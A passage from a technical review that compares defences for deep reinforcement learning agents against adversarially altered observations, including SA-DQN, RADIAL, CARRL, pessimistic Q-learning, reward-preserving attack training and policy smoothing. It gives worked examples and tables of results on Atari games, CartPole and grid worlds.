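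D(y) both sets the margin, which is half the difference in value, and weights the penalty, so confusing two nearly equal actions adds little to the penalty. Suppose an altered image can move each Q-value in the example by up to 0.6. The second action then adds 0.01 × 1.195, or about 0.012, to the penalty. The third adds 1.70 × 0.35, or about 0.6, which is about 50 times as much. If the attacker can't alter the image, the penalty is zero and the Q-values stay as they are.

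The size of the margin affects how well the agent plays. In Road Runner without an attack, the agent scored 44,495 when the margin was half the difference, 20,385 when it was a quarter, and 4,870 when it was three quarters.

Oikarinen and colleagues tested both methods with a PGD attack on every frame. They had trained all the robust agents for a limit of 1/255:

| Game | Agent | No attack | PGD, 1/255 | PGD, 3/255 | PGD, 5/255 | Greedy worst case, 1/255 |
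|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | DQN | 21 | −21 | −21 | −20.9 | −21 |
| | SA-DQN | 21 | 21 | 21 | −19.8 | 21 |
| | RADIAL | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 | 21 |
| Freeway | DQN | 33.9 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 30.0 | 30.0 | 30.1 | 27.7 | 30.0 |
| | RADIAL | 33.2 | 33.4 | 33.4 | 29.1 | 33.3 |
| Bank Heist | DQN | 1,326 | 30 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 1,238 | 1,237 | 1,213 | 1,130 | 1,197 |
| | RADIAL | 1,350 | 1,350 | 1,348 | 1,183 | 1,345 |
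| Road Runner | DQN | 43,390 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| | SA-DQN | 45,870 | 44,300 | 20,170 | 3,350 | 0 |
| | RADIAL | 44,495 | 44,445 | 39,560 | 23,820 | 45,770 |

The last column comes closest to a value-gap attack. At each step, the researchers listed every action that the bounds could not rule out and made the agent take the one with the lowest Q-value. In Road Runner, this reduced SA-DQN's score to zero, although the agent had lost very little under PGD. Either PGD missed harmful images or the bounds were loose enough to allow actions that no real image could cause.

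The PGD attack only tried to change the agent's action to any other action, and it sometimes raised the score. Oikarinen and colleagues took this as a sign that the attack was weak. *Off-Policy Actor-Critic for Adversarial Observation Robustness* (2025) says that methods that keep the agent's policy consistent are not robust enough against stronger attacks. *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning* (2026) still counts SA-DQN's regulariser and RADIAL among the main state-of-the-art methods of their kind.

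### Choosing for the worst nearby state

CARRL leaves training alone and changes how the agent chooses. Lütjens, Everett and How (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness for Deep Reinforcement Learning*, reasoned that if an attacker can move an observation by at most ε, the true state must lie within ε of what the agent sees. The agent therefore takes the action

a* = argmaxₐ min Q(s, a),

where the minimum runs over all states s within ε of the observation. Computing this minimum exactly is too slow for a robot, so CARRL uses a lower limit that takes much less time to compute.

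Suppose a robot is approaching a pedestrian, and its Q-values depend on where the pedestrian really is:

| Pedestrian's true position | Straight on | Slight turn | Sharp turn |
|---|---|---|---|
| As observed | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.50 |
| Slightly further left | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.50 |
| Slightly further right | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |
| Lowest value | −0.25 | 0.60 | 0.40 |

A greedy agent goes straight on, while CARRL makes the slight turn. If the observation is correct, the turn scores 0.10 less than going straight. If the pedestrian is further right than observed, it scores 0.85 more. Choosing uniformly at random would average 0.73 in the first case and 0.25 in the second, worse than the slight turn in both.

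CARRL does well here because a compromise exists. If the robot could only pass on the left or the right, with left worth 0.90 and right −0.80 in one possible state and the reverse in the other, either deterministic choice would risk −0.80. A coin toss would average 0.05 in both states. Zhang, Chen and colleagues proved that random policies can beat deterministic ones under observation attacks in situations of this kind.

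Lütjens and colleagues tested CARRL in a simulation where a robot had to reach a goal without hitting another moving agent. The attacker used FGSM to push the robot towards the action with the lowest Q-value. CARRL reduced collisions and raised the reward under attack, and it lost little performance when there was no attack. With ε above about 0.1, though, the robot ran away from the obstacle and never reached its goal. In CartPole, random noise reduced an ordinary agent's score from 199 to 141, and CARRL raised it to 180.

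Each decision took about 20 milliseconds, because the program ran the network separately for each of 11 actions. A single ordinary pass took about 1 millisecond. These networks were small, with two layers of 64 units.

CARRL guarantees a lower bound on the network's estimated Q-value, but the estimate itself may be wrong. Q-values also assume that the agent acts normally from the next step on, so the guarantee does not cover a series of attacks.

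### Does the protection come from training or from the choice?

A later method, belief-enriched pessimistic Q-learning, uses worst-case reasoning both to choose actions and to learn Q-values. The agent tracks its belief, the set of true states consistent with everything it has seen and done, and chooses the action with the best worst-case value over that set. *Pessimistic-Behavior / Greedy-Target Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations* (Venkatesh, Sun and Zheng, 2026) separates the two uses.

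They trained a second kind of agent, PB-GT, on data collected under attack with the pessimistic rule, but with the ordinary Bellman equation. Then they tested both sets of Q-values with greedy selection and with the worst-case rule. The main test was a grid of 25 cells, where each step costs 1, reaching the gold earns 10 and hitting the bomb costs 10. The attacker could make the agent believe it was in a neighbouring cell. Episodes ended after at most 1,000 steps. These are the average returns over 500 training runs:

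| Q-values | Rule when tested | No attack | Worst of 22 conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Greedy | 7 | −969 |
| Pessimistic | Greedy | −15 | −976 |
| Pessimistic | Worst case | −687 | −744 |
| PB-GT | Greedy | 7 | −950 |
| PB-GT | Worst case | −732 | −848 |

The 22 conditions consisted of 21 trained attackers and one condition with no attack. Switching from greedy selection to the worst-case rule improved the worst result in 89.6% of runs with pessimistic Q-values and in 76.4% with PB-GT. When both agents used the worst-case rule, pessimistic training helped further in 65.4% of runs, but the improvement was smaller. Training on attacked data and then acting greedily gave almost no protection.

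The worst-case rule performed very badly when nobody attacked. The agent's belief usually still contained three or four cells, some of them next to the bomb, and the agent was so cautious that about 70% of its unattacked episodes ran to the 1,000-step limit. In more than half of the runs with pessimistic Q-values, the agent's caution did more harm than any attacker did.

Attackers who could see the agent's belief were also far more effective. They reduced the fully pessimistic agent's average return to −435, compared with −159 for attackers trained against the same rule without seeing the belief.

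Results on CartPole were more favourable. Venkatesh and colleagues changed only the rule that ordinary DQN agents used to select actions, not their weights. Random noise reduced the greedy agents' average score from 500 to 291, and an attack that searched through 32 random candidates reduced it to 300. With the worst-case rule, the agents scored 500 in all three conditions. The protection weakened quickly as the attacks grew. When the researchers doubled the attack limit and shifted the pole's angle and speed readings by the most harmful constant amount, the agents averaged 140 over two runs.

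One alternative rule in this test, "uniform sample", seems to draw possible true states at random and apply the worst-case rule to them, rather than choose actions at random as its name suggests. It scored 287 under random noise, no better than greedy selection, and 79 against a trained attacker, compared with 213 for greedy selection. A random sample can easily miss the one state in which an action is dangerous.

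Memory also mattered. In a continuous version of the grid, an agent that considered every state near its latest observation, without using its history, averaged −26 under a search attack. An ordinary greedy agent averaged −21, and a pessimistic agent with a belief averaged 2. The researchers gave the agent the true rules of the environment to update its belief in the continuous grid and in CartPole, and an agent in the real world may not have these rules.

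The worst-case rule took 6.8 times as long per decision as greedy selection in the small grid, 2.3 times as long in the continuous one and 34 times as long in CartPole. Venkatesh and colleagues suggest using it only when the belief is large or the two best actions have similar Q-values. The second condition may be unreliable, because the agent calculates those Q-values from an image that the attacker may have altered to make a bad action look clearly best.

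### Training against an attacker of adjusted strength

Training under attack often fails because the attack is too weak, so the agent learns little, or too strong, so the agent may never earn the rewards it needs to learn from. In *Reward-Preserving Attacks For Robust Reinforcement Learning*, Schott, Gherbi and colleagues (2026) give the example of a narrow bridge. An agent can recover from a strong attack in open terrain, but the same attack on the bridge makes crossing impossible.

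Their attacker therefore adjusts its strength in every state. It must leave the agent able to achieve

Q_attack(s, a) ≥ Q_worst(s, a) + α [Q_normal(s, a) − Q_worst(s, a)].

Q_normal is the best achievable return without an attack, Q_worst is the best under the strongest allowed attack, and Q_attack is the best under the adjusted attack. If Q_normal is 10, Q_worst is −2 and α is 0.6, the attacker must keep Q_attack at or above 5.2. The gap between Q_normal and Q_worst compares two levels of attack, so it differs from the value gap, which compares two actions.

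In practice, a network estimates the return for each attack strength. The attacker finds the largest strength that meets the condition and usually picks a strength at or below it. Schott and colleagues tested this on Half-Cheetah, a simulated running robot with continuous actions, where an α of 0.6 worked best. The resulting agents withstood attacks of many strengths better than agents trained with a constant or uniformly random strength, and they also performed better when there was no attack.

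The experiment used only three training runs per setting and did not test attacks limited to critical moments. The method could be vulnerable to such attacks, because its training attacks are mildest in states like the bridge, where an attack can do the most lasting harm. A value-gap attacker would often choose the same states and would have no reason to make its attacks mild.

### Images that change their meaning

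All the defences so far that set a limit on the attacker assume that the altered observation stays close to the true one. *Diffusion Guided Adversarial State Perturbations in Reinforcement Learning* argues that they look strong partly because attacks with small pixel limits can barely change what an image means. Its attack, SHIFT, uses a diffusion model, a type of image generator, to produce a realistic image of a different state that fits what the agent has seen before. SHIFT broke the existing defences it was tested on, including the most sophisticated ones.

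In Pong, for example, such an image could show the ball in a different place. An agent that moves towards the false ball is responding correctly to what it sees, so keeping its choice stable under tiny changes does not help. The worst-case rule also fails if the true state lies outside the set that the agent considers.

Policy smoothing, which adds random noise to each observation, has the same limitation. Suppose the ball covers four pixels and differs from the background by 0.5 on a scale from 0 to 1. Moving it changes eight pixels by 0.5 each. The Euclidean length of this change is 1.41, four times the largest budget in the Atari tests of CAMP, the training method for smoothed agents. Actions chosen uniformly at random avoid this limitation because they do not depend on the image.

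### Compared with random choice

The defences differ in what they cost and what they guarantee:

| Defence | Return without an attack | Extra computing | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-DQN | Same as DQN in Pong, 12% lower in Freeway | About three times the training time | Certified actions cannot change within the pixel limit |
| RADIAL | About the same as DQN | About half SA-DQN's training time | Certified actions cannot change within the pixel limit |
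| CARRL | Slightly lower if ε is small | About 20 times as long per decision | Lower limit on the network's Q-value |
| Pessimistic Q-learning | Unchanged in CartPole, disastrous in the small grid | 2 to 34 times as long per decision | None on the return |
| Reward-preserving training | Higher than with other training attacks tested | Extra networks during training | None |
| Policy smoothing | Often lower | Very little per decision | Lower limit on the chance of reaching a given total reward |
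| Uniformly random share of actions | Lower, mostly in critical states | None | Attacker cannot influence that share |

Oikarinen and colleagues' experiments also allow a direct comparison between deterministic and random choice. They trained agents with PPO on three games whose levels vary, then let the same agents either take the most probable action or draw an action from their probabilities. These are the average scores on the full range of levels, without an attack and with a PGD attack of 5/255 on every frame:

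| Game | Choice | PPO, no attack | PPO, attacked | RADIAL, no attack | RADIAL, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FruitBot | Most probable | 26.09 | 8.51 | 26.08 | 25.81 |
| | Random draw | 24.63 | 7.37 | 22.18 | 21.82 |
| CoinRun | Most probable | 6.65 | 3.36 | 6.66 | 6.67 |
| | Random draw | 7.99 | 5.64 | 7.14 | 6.89 |
| Jumper | Most probable | 4.22 | 3.15 | 3.85 | 3.59 |
| | Random draw | 5.84 | 4.55 | 5.52 | 5.53 |

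Choosing actions at random raised the PPO agents' scores under attack in CoinRun and Jumper, but it also raised their scores without an attack. It clearly reduced the loss caused by the attack only in CoinRun, from 3.29 to 2.35 points. In Jumper the loss grew slightly, from 1.07 to 1.29 points, and in FruitBot it stayed at about 17 points. With RADIAL training, the loss was at most 0.36 points in any game, with or without random action choice. The attack was not timed to critical moments or designed to cause the worst action, so a value-gap attack might have produced a different ranking.
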